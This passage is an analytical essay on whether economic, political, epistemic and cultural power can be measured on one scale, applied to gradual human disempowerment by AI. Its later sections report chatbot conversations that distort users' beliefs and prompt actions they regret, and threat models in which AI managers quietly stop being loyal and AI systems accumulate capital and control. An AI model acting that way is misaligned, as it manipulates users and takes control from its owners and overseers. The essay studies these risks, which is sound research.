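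Russell wanted social scientists to look for the laws by which one form of power changes into another. Physicists had already found such laws for energy. In the 1840s, James Joule used falling weights to stir water and measured how much the water warmed. In modern units, warming a gram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 joules, whether the energy comes from a falling weight or an electric current. Because this rate is constant, physicists can measure heat and motion in the same unit. No engine can turn all its heat into motion, but physicists can still account for the heat it doesn't convert.

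Nobody has found a similar constant for power. If a party spends a fortune on an election and loses, we have no reason to think the missing influence exists somewhere else. Russell's examples show that conversion is possible, often in both directions, but he gives no rates.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons described power as a "generalized medium of political process" that plays the role money plays in the economy (quoted in David Baldwin's *Money and Power*). Karl Deutsch, who worked with Parsons, described what people exchange. In a simple case, a group supports a ruler in return for one decision. In a larger system, citizens offer general loyalty and leaders take general responsibility, including for decisions that some of their supporters dislike.

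The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu came closest to proposing a unit when he suggested labour time as a common measure for different kinds of capital. *The Forms of Capital*, his essay from the 1980s, distinguishes economic capital from cultural capital, such as knowledge and qualifications, and from social capital, which consists of useful connections. Converting one into another takes work. Parents can pay school fees, but their child still has to spend years studying, and a host may have to buy strangers many dinners before any of them will do him a favour. Bourdieu's measure counts both the labour already stored in the capital and the labour needed to convert it.

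Labour time measures the work that goes into a conversion, which may differ from the benefit it produces. Two students can work equally hard for the same degree and leave with very different prospects. Bourdieu also noticed that a qualification becomes less valuable as more people earn it, which he described as a change in the conversion rate between academic and economic capital. The rate might therefore worsen while a student is still working towards a degree.

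### Power to do what

In a 1957 paper, Robert Dahl wrote that one person, A, has power over another, B, "to the extent that" A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. *Conceptions of power and an overview* (2020) presents this definition as a version of Russell's idea, with power causing effects in other people's behaviour. The phrase "to the extent that" seems to imply a quantity, but the kinds of action that A can get out of B may vary a great deal.

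Dahl called the matters on which A can influence others the scope of A's power. A bishop may decide what a congregation sings but have no effect on how it votes. Dahl also ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and, separately, on tax and economic policy. Combining the two rankings into one would require deciding how much influence over a tax is worth a given amount of influence over a treaty. Lazar similarly distinguishes the degree of someone's power over another person from its scope, which is the share of that person's life it covers.

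Dahl left room for such comparisons. In a passage that Baldwin quotes in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, he wrote that researchers must use their research and theory to decide which kinds of power are comparable. He thought this no more arbitrary than deciding how to classify animals or plants. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the comparison depend on the researcher's purpose, which an exchange rate was supposed to prevent.

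Economists can usually ignore scope because money buys most things from most people. Baldwin points out that money also provides a standard of value, and that it could not work as a medium of exchange without one. An economy with 500,000 goods and no money would have about 125 billion exchange rates, one for each pair of goods. People avoid this by agreeing to state every price in terms of one thing, such as gold or beads.

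Parsons accepted that power was harder to measure than money but still thought the two worked in similar ways. Baldwin thinks this difference ruins the comparison, because politics without a standard of value for power is like an economy without money, in which people have to barter.

Anyone can count soldiers, votes and police badges. The difficulty is that people have never agreed how many soldiers a vote is worth. Baldwin suggests that prehistoric people may have found political power easier to measure than purchasing power, if they all judged it by physical strength. His argument therefore allows for a common unit of political power if people ever agree on one.

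In his later article, Baldwin argues that someone with an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, whereas a country with a nuclear deterrent will have trouble turning it into leadership of the world's poorer countries. He accepts that some resources, such as money, time, information and a reputation for carrying out threats, are useful in more situations than others. But he thinks no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money is in a market.

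A resource can also become a liability. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose, and a country's nuclear weapons make it harder for one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. If the same weapons help in one situation and do harm in another, they have no single value that applies to both.

Baldwin's main example of what goes wrong is a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official. In 1975, Cline added each country's scores for population and territory, economic capability, and military capability, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategy and will. The United States received 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. Much of the gap came from the multiplier, since Cline gave American strategy 0.3 and Soviet strategy 0.8. The formula adds economic points to military points one for one, regardless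 of what a country is trying to do or whom it is trying to influence.

### Force as a possible currency

Military power may be an exception. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' competition for power and security, tend to regard it as highly fungible, according to *fungibility of military power and imperatives for small nations*. Robert Art defended a moderate version of this view in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), arguing that military power affects other issues partly by spilling over into them. For example, countries that feel safe under American protection may be readier to trade with one another. A state can also link issues deliberately, by hinting to an ally that it may withdraw the troops defending the ally if the ally refuses a trade agreement.

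Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered him in the same issue of the journal with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. Baldwin objects that such arguments confuse having a lot of power with having power that converts easily. A rich person can buy more than a poor person because she has more dollars, though each of her dollars is no easier to exchange than anyone else's. Likewise, a country with a huge army may get its way on many issues even if force converts poorly into other kinds of power.

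If Art is right, force can be converted into power in other domains, but the conversion rate would still vary from one bargain to the next. A state might get a trade concession in return for a garrison if its ally fears invasion, but nothing for the same garrison if the ally doesn't.

Ross (2018) examined the opposite conversion, from economic power to influence over security, in several East Asian countries' relations with China. He argues that economic dependence on a great power is not enough by itself to change which side a small state takes, and that China's growing economic power cannot be converted into influence over the region's security. This result is useful because trade gave China an obvious resource to convert. But it concerns states, which have armies and allies, and a household that depends on one employer or government payment may find it much harder to refuse demands.

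Failed attempts to convert one kind of power into another rarely settle whether power is fungible. When the United States lost in Vietnam, people who believed that military power was fungible could say that its leaders had lacked skill or determination. Baldwin compares this to blaming a card player for wasting a good hand when the hand was good for bridge and the game was poker. He proposes that researchers assume a resource works only in particular situations until they find evidence that it works more widely. By that standard, someone who wanted to treat a loss of income and a loss of votes as amounts of one thing would first have to show that people can exchange income and votes for each other.

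### Exchanges that a society blocks

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished two complaints that people often make together. One is that a small group has a monopoly of some good, such as land. The other is that the good is "dominant", meaning that whoever has it can use it to get most other goods. (This is unrelated to one profile's dominance over another.) A few families might own all the land in a country where land cannot buy a court judgment, a university place or a seat in parliament, while in another country everyone might own some money and money might buy all three.

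Walzer thought reformers had paid too much attention to monopoly. If a government shares out money equally but lets it buy everything, some people will soon have more of it, and then more of everything else. He preferred to limit what each good could buy, and listed "blocked exchanges" that societies forbid, such as the sale of votes, official decisions and court verdicts.

A ban works better when cheating is difficult. Before 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted and evict those who defied him. The secret ballot made it much harder for landlords to punish tenants for their votes, and for buyers to check that they had got the votes they paid for.

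Baldwin also sees an advantage in power that applies in only a few domains. A police officer's badge gives authority over a narrow range of matters, whereas membership of the ruling party in a totalitarian state may bring power at home, in shops and on the street. He suspects that restricting power in this way helps to keep government limited, and that we might not want a political equivalent of money even if we could have one.

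If convertibility depends partly on laws, the number of separate dimensions can change when the laws do. Suppose one resident of a town has 900 in savings, another has 100, and each has one vote. While the town bans the sale of votes, we need two numbers to describe what each resident has. If the town lifts the ban and votes trade at a steady price of 10, one number is enough, because the residents have the equivalent of 910 and 110 in savings.

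Even a steady market price for power may be a poor measure of what people lose collectively when they sell it. Suppose a town has 100 voters and spends $10,000 a year. A single vote rarely decides an election, so residents may be happy to sell theirs for $10 each. A property developer could then buy 51 votes, and with them control of the whole budget, for $510. At that price, all 100 votes are worth only $1,000, a tenth of the annual budget they control. The developer is also unlikely to sell any votes back for $10 if he would lose his majority, so the town may be unable to reverse sales that each seller thought could be undone.

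Governments have never completely blocked the exchange of wealth for influence. Most democracies no longer require voters to own property, but *The Oligarchs Charter*, in La Vie des idées, presents Timothy Kuhner's argument that politics is still subservient to capital. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) takes up Jeffrey Winters's claim that liberal democracies are really oligarchies because they have tried and failed to separate property from political power. Claassen adds that only "discretionary property", which its owner is free to invest, can bring political power.

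Suppose a million households in the imagined country each receive 40,000 a year and need 39,000 for rent, food and other costs. Together they have a billion to spare. An investor with a spare billion can spend it on a campaign tomorrow, but the households would first have to find one another and agree. How much influence money buys therefore depends on who holds it. Households could score high on income and still have very little ability to buy back lost political control.

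### Wealth and control in an AI economy

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. Companies can do this by lobbying and by owning media. If voters tried to use the state to protect human livelihoods, the companies would have a reason to resist and the money to do it.

A company might spend 10 million on lobbying and win a subsidy worth 30 million. Its influence was then worth 10 million judged by what it cost and 30 million judged by what it earned. Currency traders occasionally find a similar gap, where they can change pounds into dollars and back at a profit, but their trades quickly close it. If a gap stays open, the exchange rates don't give either currency a consistent value. A loss on the round trip would be less of a problem, because we could treat it as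 a fee.

The feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires companies to earn more by turning money into political influence and back than by making an ordinary investment. Converting power this way could make losses of control in different domains rise and fall together, but it would also leave us without a consistent exchange rate for adding those losses up.

Beren Millidge, in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, thinks humans are unlikely to keep control of an AI economy by owning it, even if the transition is peaceful. He compares humans with the feudal aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. They seemed well placed to profit from factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become minor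 figures or lost their importance entirely.

Millidge gives several reasons. Most of the growth came from new businesses, which outsiders could not easily identify or invest in, and successful factory owners could often expand using their profits instead of a landowner's money. Landowners also knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything above subsistence. They could not judge what a mill would earn on the same land, so the mill owner kept more of the gains. Millidge thinks AI systems that act on their own behalf could accumulate capital in the same way, even if humans owned all of it at first.

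He calculates that if the existing owners keep only half of their share of the economy in each "economic generation", they will have about 3% after five. They could still grow richer throughout if the economy grew fast enough.

Land was easy to convert. An aristocrat could sell a farm and buy shares in a canal, and a canal investor could buy a farm. But the exchange rate changed. An estate that would have paid for ten mills in one decade might have paid for only one a few decades later, so anyone who measured the aristocracy's power in acres would have missed most of its decline.

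Some readers of Millidge's post object that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich. Others reply that this confuses the few families who kept their position with a much larger class that mostly lost it. There were only 168 English peers in 1707, for example, while one estimate puts the number of nobles in eighteenth-century Europe at 3 to 4 million. The heirs' wealth is compatible with Millidge's argument anyway, because the argument is about relative power.

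Another reader raises a more serious difficulty, that aristocrats lost control partly because industrialists and workers had interests of their own. If the new managers and workers were AI systems fully loyal to their owners, the people who held most of the capital would in effect command most of them too. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* discusses a related argument, that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so today's shares of wealth would last forever.

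Millidge doubts that ownership brings much control. Shareholders today know far less about a company than its managers do, and often own small stakes in so many companies that they have little reason to study any of them. AI managers could be faster and better informed, which would widen the gap. Humans might therefore lose control of companies well before they lost ownership. If AI managers were perfectly loyal, much of this worry would go away, but owners could find a small failure of loyalty very hard to detect.

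He also expects people to keep political power for longer than economic power, because welfare states have been growing and could pass on some of the wealth that AI creates. People would then be using votes to obtain income. Oil states are a less hopeful example. The income people could obtain by voting would depend on whether the government still feared losing an election and could still tax the owners of AI systems, and either could change within a few years.

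## What the data show about losses moving together

To find out whether losses of control move together, researchers would have to score the same population's economic, political, epistemic and cultural control every year, through periods when AI spread quickly and periods when it spread slowly. No public dataset appears to do this for AI. The nearest evidence comes from oil states, the history of women's rights and early studies of chatbot users.

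Much of this evidence compares countries, which can give the wrong idea of what happens within them. The scores below are invented, and 10 means full control.

| Country | Economic control, 2000 | Economic control, 2020 | Political control, 2000 | Political control, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The six pairs of scores correlate at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none. Yet people in every country gained economic control and lost political control. The correlation is high only because people in country C had far more of both to begin with. Anyone who used it to predict that economic gains would protect political control in country B would be wrong.

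Following one country over time avoids this mistake but risks another, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Suppose a country's economic loss over five years is 1%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%, and its political loss is 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 7%. The two series correlate at 0.97. But the economic loss grows by 2, 1, 2 and 1 points and the political loss by 1, 2, 1 and 2, so whenever one speeds up, the other slows down. There would be better evidence of a link if an unusually bad year for economic control was also a bad year for political control, or if bad years for one regularly followed bad years for the other.

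### Oil states

Kulveit and colleagues rely on oil states as a precedent because a government with oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work. Many studies have found that governments tend to become more democratic as incomes rise. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001; not the Ross who studied China's neighbours) tested whether this holds when the income comes from oil. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that oil exporters were more likely to be authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not.

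Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens demands for democracy. They can also pay for stronger security forces. Finally, growth from oil exports may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually support democracy. A government that taxed AI companies could also keep other taxes low and pay for stronger security forces. The explanation about social change applies less well, because many of the countries likely to automate early already have educated populations and long experience of elections.

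Countries with oil may have had authoritarian governments for older reasons, such as colonial rule. Political scientists who doubted the link between oil and authoritarianism have therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases tracking how much of a government's revenue came from oil, gas and minerals. They found little sign that growing reliance on such revenue makes a country less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several time-series methods and similarly found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on civil liberties, political rights or Polity, a widely used democracy score.

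There are also exceptions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers with long-standing dictatorships, became democratic at the end of the twentieth century.

A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), found robust evidence for a narrower claim, that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This could be true even if oil never turned a democracy into a dictatorship. The imagined country starts as a democracy, so the finding doesn't show that its elections will lose their effect. It does suggest that if citizens lost political control, a government with its own source of money would be harder to remove.

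Both sides of the dispute over whether economic and political control move together can cite the same oil states, because they can define economic control differently. In the rich Gulf monarchies, citizens have had comfortable incomes but little political control for decades, so the two diverge if economic control means income. But if it means being able to withhold something the state needs, most of these citizens have little economic control either.

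### Women's political empowerment

Data on women's empowerment cover a longer period and separate more kinds of control. Sundström, Paxton and colleagues (2015), in *Women's Political Empowerment*, built an index for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects experts' ratings of political life. It covers more than 170 countries between 1900 and 2012 and has three parts:

- **Civil liberties** include freedom of movement, property rights, freedom from forced labour and access to justice.
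- **Civil society participation** combines freedom to discuss politics, participation in civil society organisations and women's share of journalists.
- **Political participation** combines women's share of seats in the legislature with experts' judgments of how men and women share power.

The table shows how strongly these parts correlate. It also includes a comparison from the Cingranelli and Richards (CIRI) human rights data, which score women's economic and political rights separately from 1981 onwards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that we could predict from the other.

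| Measures | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties and civil society participation | 0.755 | 57% |
| Civil society participation and political participation | 0.727 | 53% |
| Civil liberties and political participation | 0.466 | 22% |
| CIRI economic rights and CIRI political rights | 0.35 | 12% |

All four correlations are positive, so in countries where women have more of one kind of control, they usually have more of the others. But women's economic rights only weakly predict their political rights. The V-Dem index as a whole correlates with CIRI economic rights at 0.51, which is higher but still leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

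Some much higher correlations come partly from overlap between the measures. For example, V-Dem's political participation score correlates at 0.82 with the Gender Empowerment Measure, which the United Nations used to publish, partly because both include women's political participation. An index of disempowerment would have the same problem if, say, media ownership counted towards both its economic and its epistemic scores.

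The parts can also move in opposite directions. In Russia in the early 1990s, women's civil liberties and civil society participation rose quickly as communist rule ended, while their share of seats in the legislature fell sharply. An average of the three would partly hide this divergence. But seats in a Soviet legislature had carried little power, so the fall probably overstates how much influence women lost. Counting seats has the same weakness when used to measure people's control over AI, because people could keep their positions after the decisions had moved elsewhere.

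Sundström and colleagues also modelled changes within 147 countries. When a country became more democratic, all three scores tended to rise, but by different amounts. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and their coefficients imply that a rise of ten points on the 21-point Polity scale would eventually add about 0.24 to women's civil liberties but only 0.12 to their political participation. Rising income per person had a lasting effect on civil society participation and political participation, but no significant effect on civil liberties. They describe this analysis as oversimplified, partly because women's empowerment may itself promote growth, but it still shows that a shared cause can move several kinds of control in the same direction by different amounts.

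Most of the scores are experts' ratings, and an expert with a good general impression of a country may rate everything in it a little too highly. That would make the parts look more closely linked than they are. The National Academies' *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025), a review that also covers surveys of individual women, found too little research on whether existing measures of empowerment are valid and reliable. Researchers still need to check whether scores from different places and years are comparable.

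The history of women's rights is mainly one of gains, and losses may follow a different pattern. Women often won property rights before the vote, but that doesn't mean people who lose control to AI will lose the vote first and property rights later.

### What one strong factor would show

Factor analysis can test whether a single hidden quantity, called a factor, could explain the correlations among several measures. Each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that connects two measures, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. For example, if economic control had a loading of 0.9 and political control 0.8, their correlation should be 0.72. Researchers look for one set of loadings that reproduces all the correlations.

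Sundström and colleagues used this method to combine the four measures of civil liberties. All four loadings were between 0.73 and 0.80. Women's property rights had a loading of 0.774, so they shared about 60% of their variation with the factor, and the other 40% was separate.

The paper does not claim that one factor explains all three parts of the index, and its correlations show that one factor can't do so exactly. Civil society participation correlates with civil liberties at 0.755 and with political participation at 0.727. If one factor explained everything, civil liberties and political participation would correlate at about 0.55 (0.755 × 0.727) if civil society participation measured that factor perfectly, and higher if it didn't. Their actual correlation is 0.466, so something else must be lowering it. Communist countries that gave women many seats and few liberties are probably part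 of the explanation.

If future data on AI fit a single factor, with loadings above 0.9 in every domain, that would be strong evidence that losses had moved together in the places and years the data covered, but it wouldn't show that the losses were all the same thing.

In the two-domain model, for example, economic and political losses would correlate almost perfectly once their ratio had settled. Researchers using factor analysis would then find one strong factor, although the model contains two separate losses. They would get a similar factor if the losses never affected each other but had a common cause, such as the spread of AI. The factor might then track how much AI a country used, which is not itself a loss of control.

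A factor is also a poor guide to which losses matter most. If the courts stayed independent while people lost control of everything else, judicial independence would have a loading close to zero. It would barely affect a score based on the factor, even though it might be the protection people valued most.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, has some of the most direct data on AI and disempowerment, but only for individual conversations. Two Anthropic researchers wrote it with two of Kulveit's co-authors. They analysed about 1.5 million randomly chosen consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

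Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or distort her value judgments by pressuring her to put economic needs above the environment. She could also act against her values by submitting a public comment written by the chatbot that didn't express what she thought.

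Transcripts rarely reveal what people truly value, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and left about 110,000. A stronger model then rated each one's potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. In a separate test, the first model removed about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one type of distortion.

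| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The data probably undercount cases where distortion actually happened, because someone who regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote may never return to say so.

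Separate rates for the three types don't show whether they occur together. The researchers analysed patterns in 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs and 7,883 with the same potential to distort value judgments. Assuming all of these came from the December sample, about 38 conversations would be in both groups if the two types were independent, and as many as 7,200 if they always occurred together. Some overlap is likely because both types often concern the people in users' lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

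The types also develop differently. Conversations with potential to distort beliefs usually escalated, as users built on each confirmation the chatbot gave them. Most conversations with potential to distort value judgments or actions stayed at about the same level. Users who had acted on distorted beliefs mostly kept believing them, while users who had sent messages written by the chatbot often regretted it immediately.

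This difference affected how users rated their conversations. In a separate set of over 500,000 interactions rated by users, about 80% received a thumbs up. The share was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. It was also above average when there were signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted, but well below average when there were signs that their actions had. Users seem able to notice that they have acted against their values, but not that they believe something false. Companies that train chatbots on such ratings could therefore reward some of the losses that users are least able to detect.

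The rated interactions run from October 2024 to November 2025, and potential for all three distortions became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. This is the closest *Who's in Charge?* comes to showing losses rising together over time. But the people who gave ratings changed from month to month, and their reasons for rating may have changed too. For example, if newer models made fewer mistakes in routine work, fewer people would have complained about those mistakes, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. The mix of topics did change, but potential for distortion also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in mix can't fully explain the increase.

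Individual transcripts can't show a loss of control across society. Someone could lose her job to an AI system and live under a government that ignored her vote, yet have only accurate and helpful conversations with a chatbot. The definition also leaves out the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of this kind.

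### Personal gains without collective ones

People can also feel more capable in their own lives without feeling they have more influence over society. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, participants kept diaries, and researchers interviewed them and observed them at home and at work.

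Participants most often said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. They mentioned fewer gains in navigating or influencing large systems and institutions, though one father in Singapore felt better able to judge the clinicians who treated his autistic son. People who gained personal agency rarely felt they could influence what AI would do to society. A German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about it.

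The same person could also report both a gain and a loss in private life. An American participant said AI had improved his data analysis at work, but having to resist using it for a simple sum made him worry that it was weakening his ability to think for himself. People with less stable lives tended to report the largest gains. One woman with several jobs and little support from family or friends used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser.

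This is some evidence for a profile, because the same people reported different changes in different kinds of control. But the sample was small, and the participants had all chosen to use AI every day. Beacock and colleagues also warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability or real influence, so someone who felt more in control might have lost control without noticing.

### Why more AI use need not mean less control

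Researchers lack direct measures of control, so they often use indicators of how widely people use AI. Every domain has such indicators, but each leaves an important question unanswered.

| Domain | Sign of AI's growing role | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | More firms use AI, or labour's share of income falls | Whether workers can still bargain, and whether AI caused the fall |
| Political | Officials and legislators use AI to write and advise | Who decides what the text or advice is for |
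| Epistemic | AI changes people's opinions in persuasion trials | Whether people can still check what they hear |
| Cultural | AI writes more of what people read | Whether people still choose what to make and keep |

*Who's in Charge?* cites several studies that found signs of this kind. An analysis of parliamentary language from September 2025 suggests that some British MPs use chatbots to write speeches. In a 2023 experiment, people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model expressed different opinions as a result. Other researchers found that AI assistance can make people's ideas and writing more alike. None of these studies followed one population across all four domains, so they can't show whether losses move together.

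Surveys of AI use also might not be measuring losses at all. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered. For example, AI might write 90% of the code at two companies. At one, engineers decide what to build, understand the result and could switch to another supplier within a week. At the other, nobody can explain how the billing system works, and the company would fail if its supplier raised prices. Both companies would get the same score on a survey of AI use. Similarly, an MP who uses a chatbot to put her own argument into clearer English has lost much less than one who reads out whatever it suggests.

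In any test of whether losses move together, rising AI use could look like a shared loss of control. Companies, ministries, newspapers and musicians can all use the same few AI systems, and will probably use them more as the systems improve. Measures of AI use would then rise in all four domains at once, and a factor analysis would find one strong factor even if people had lost control in only one domain, or in none.

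*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews of the people who use it in each sector. Researchers could also test whether people can predict how a system will behave, since someone who can't predict it will find it harder to use for their own purposes. Or they could ask people whether they feel disempowered. Asking them may work for lost income or for messages they regret sending, but the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest it would miss many distorted beliefs.

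Testing reviewers with decisions they ought to reject would also miss some failures. A commenter on the post notes that institutions can fail even when a reviewer notices the problem. A hospital might ignore a correct warning because it feared legal liability, or respond too late to help the patient. Researchers who checked only whether the reviewer flagged the mistake would record that people were in control.

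## When several measures can be combined into one

Even with perfect data, researchers who scored people's control in four domains would have four numbers for each country. They would need a formula to combine these into one number, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same countries differently.

Suppose researchers have scored how much control people in three invented countries still have, where 0 means none and 1 means full control.

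| Country | Economic | Political | Epistemic | Cultural | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.376 |

The mean adds the four scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which gives a lower result than the mean when the scores are uneven. People in country A, who are prosperous but have little political influence, have kept more control than people in country B according to the mean, but less according to the geometric mean.

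Whether A or B leads also depends on the weights. A is 0.4 ahead of B on economic control and 0.3 behind on political control, and their other scores are equal. A leads under a weighted mean only if the political weight is less than 4/3 of the economic weight, and under a weighted geometric mean only if it is less than about 0.85 of the economic weight.

C comes last by both formulas, whatever the weights, because A and B both dominate it.

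### What a sum requires

Adding scores requires comparable units. A step of 0.1 in economic control must always be worth the same multiple of a step of 0.1 in political control. A foot is always 0.3048 metres, but there is no standard ratio between an income and a vote. People do exchange money for influence, but the rates vary too much to provide one.

Suppose the researchers decide that full economic control, the top of the economic scale, would be twice what they had assumed. They halve every economic score, so A's falls to 0.45 and B's to 0.25. B now has the higher mean, 0.513 to A's 0.488, although nothing has changed in either country.

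The geometric mean avoids this problem, because halving the economic scores lowers every country's result by the same proportion. But its ranking can change when a scale's zero point moves. If the researchers decide that people with a political score of 0 still had a little influence, and add 0.1 to every political score, A ranks first on the geometric mean, by 0.600 to 0.596. The ranking on the ordinary mean doesn't change, because every country's mean rises by 0.025.

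The ordinary mean needs a common unit, and the geometric mean needs a true zero in every domain. Complete disempowerment in a domain could serve as that zero, but the geometric mean would then be 0 for people who had lost all their political control and kept everything else.

A sum also requires that the trade-off between any two domains doesn't depend on the others. If a gain of 0.2 in economic control makes up for a loss of 0.1 in political control, it has to do so whether people's epistemic score is 0.9 or 0.1. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three domains, a complete and continuous ranking that meets this condition for every group of domains can be written as a sum if we first convert each score to a suitable scale. The geometric mean meets the condition because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. If the condition fails, no sum will give the right ranking, whatever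 scales or weights we choose.

It would fail if political rights were worth little to people who could not form independent beliefs. Suppose that we multiply political control by epistemic control, and score countries A and B by this rule:

economic + 2 × political × epistemic

We can ignore any separate terms for epistemic and cultural control, because the two countries have the same scores on both. With an epistemic score of 0.6, A gets 1.26 and B gets 1.22. If the epistemic score rises to 0.9 in both countries, A gets 1.44 and B gets 1.58, which reverses their order. In a sum, equal epistemic terms cancel out, so the same change could not reverse the order.

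Something like this rule seems right for voters whose beliefs AI forms. But a vote doesn't lose all its value when people are badly informed. Voters who can't judge a trade policy still know whether they have enough to eat, and they can remove a government that lets them go hungry. So the trade-off probably depends on epistemic control, but less sharply than the rule implies. A sum of the measures might be accurate enough for countries with similar epistemic scores but badly wrong for countries whose scores differ a lot.

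Researchers could still add the measures together if they scored only *effective* political control, which would already be low for voters who could not think for themselves. But the total would then include the loss of independent thinking twice, once on its own and once in the score for political control.

The same problem arises with more ordinary goods. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) points out that access to a school is worth more to a household with children. He uses "mashup index" for a composite whose designers can choose almost any components and weights, because no theory determines the choice. An index of disempowerment would be a mashup index in this sense. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but economists can use market prices as weights and have a long literature on when those prices are poor weights.

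### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index is the best-known precedent. It combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of national income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from the arithmetic mean of the three to their geometric mean.

The UNDP changed the formula because a plain mean treats the three scores as perfect substitutes. A country can make up for a poor score in one with a good score in another, at the same rate however poor the first score gets. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UNDP's report office, defended the new formula in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He explained that with a geometric mean, a country benefits more from improving whatever it has least of. The same argument would appeal to people who think that A's prosperity shouldn't fully compensate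 for its weak politics.

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra annual income that would keep the index unchanged if people lived a year less. Ravallion calculated this price for the new formula in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011). It was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. If Zimbabwe's government had raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year, its index would have risen. The richest country's average income was 460 times the poorest country's, but its price for a year of life was over 17,000 times as high.

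Zimbabwe's income per person was $176, and the scale for income started at $163, so its income score was about 0.01. The formula multiplies the life expectancy score by that number, so longer lives hardly raised the index. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) repeats Ravallion's finding that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 to catch up with the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Much of this effect came from the scale's starting point, which Ravallion (2011) called arguably too high in a World Bank blog post. If the scale had started at $100, Zimbabwe's income score would have been about seven times as high and its overall index almost twice as high.

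An index of disempowerment could easily have the same fault. Suppose the poor community that governs itself scores 0.02 for economic control and 0.7 for political control, and the index is the geometric mean of the two. The community's overall score would rise if its political control fell to 0.6 while its economic control rose to just 0.0234. A mining company could cite the index to support a deal with those effects.

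Anand objects most strongly to how the geometric mean treats zeros. If a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, its geometric mean is 0. Raising the life expectancy score to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at 0, whereas the ordinary mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Anand wants the UNDP to go back to the ordinary mean, partly because it gives an extra year of life the same weight in every country and lets readers see how much each component contributes to the total.

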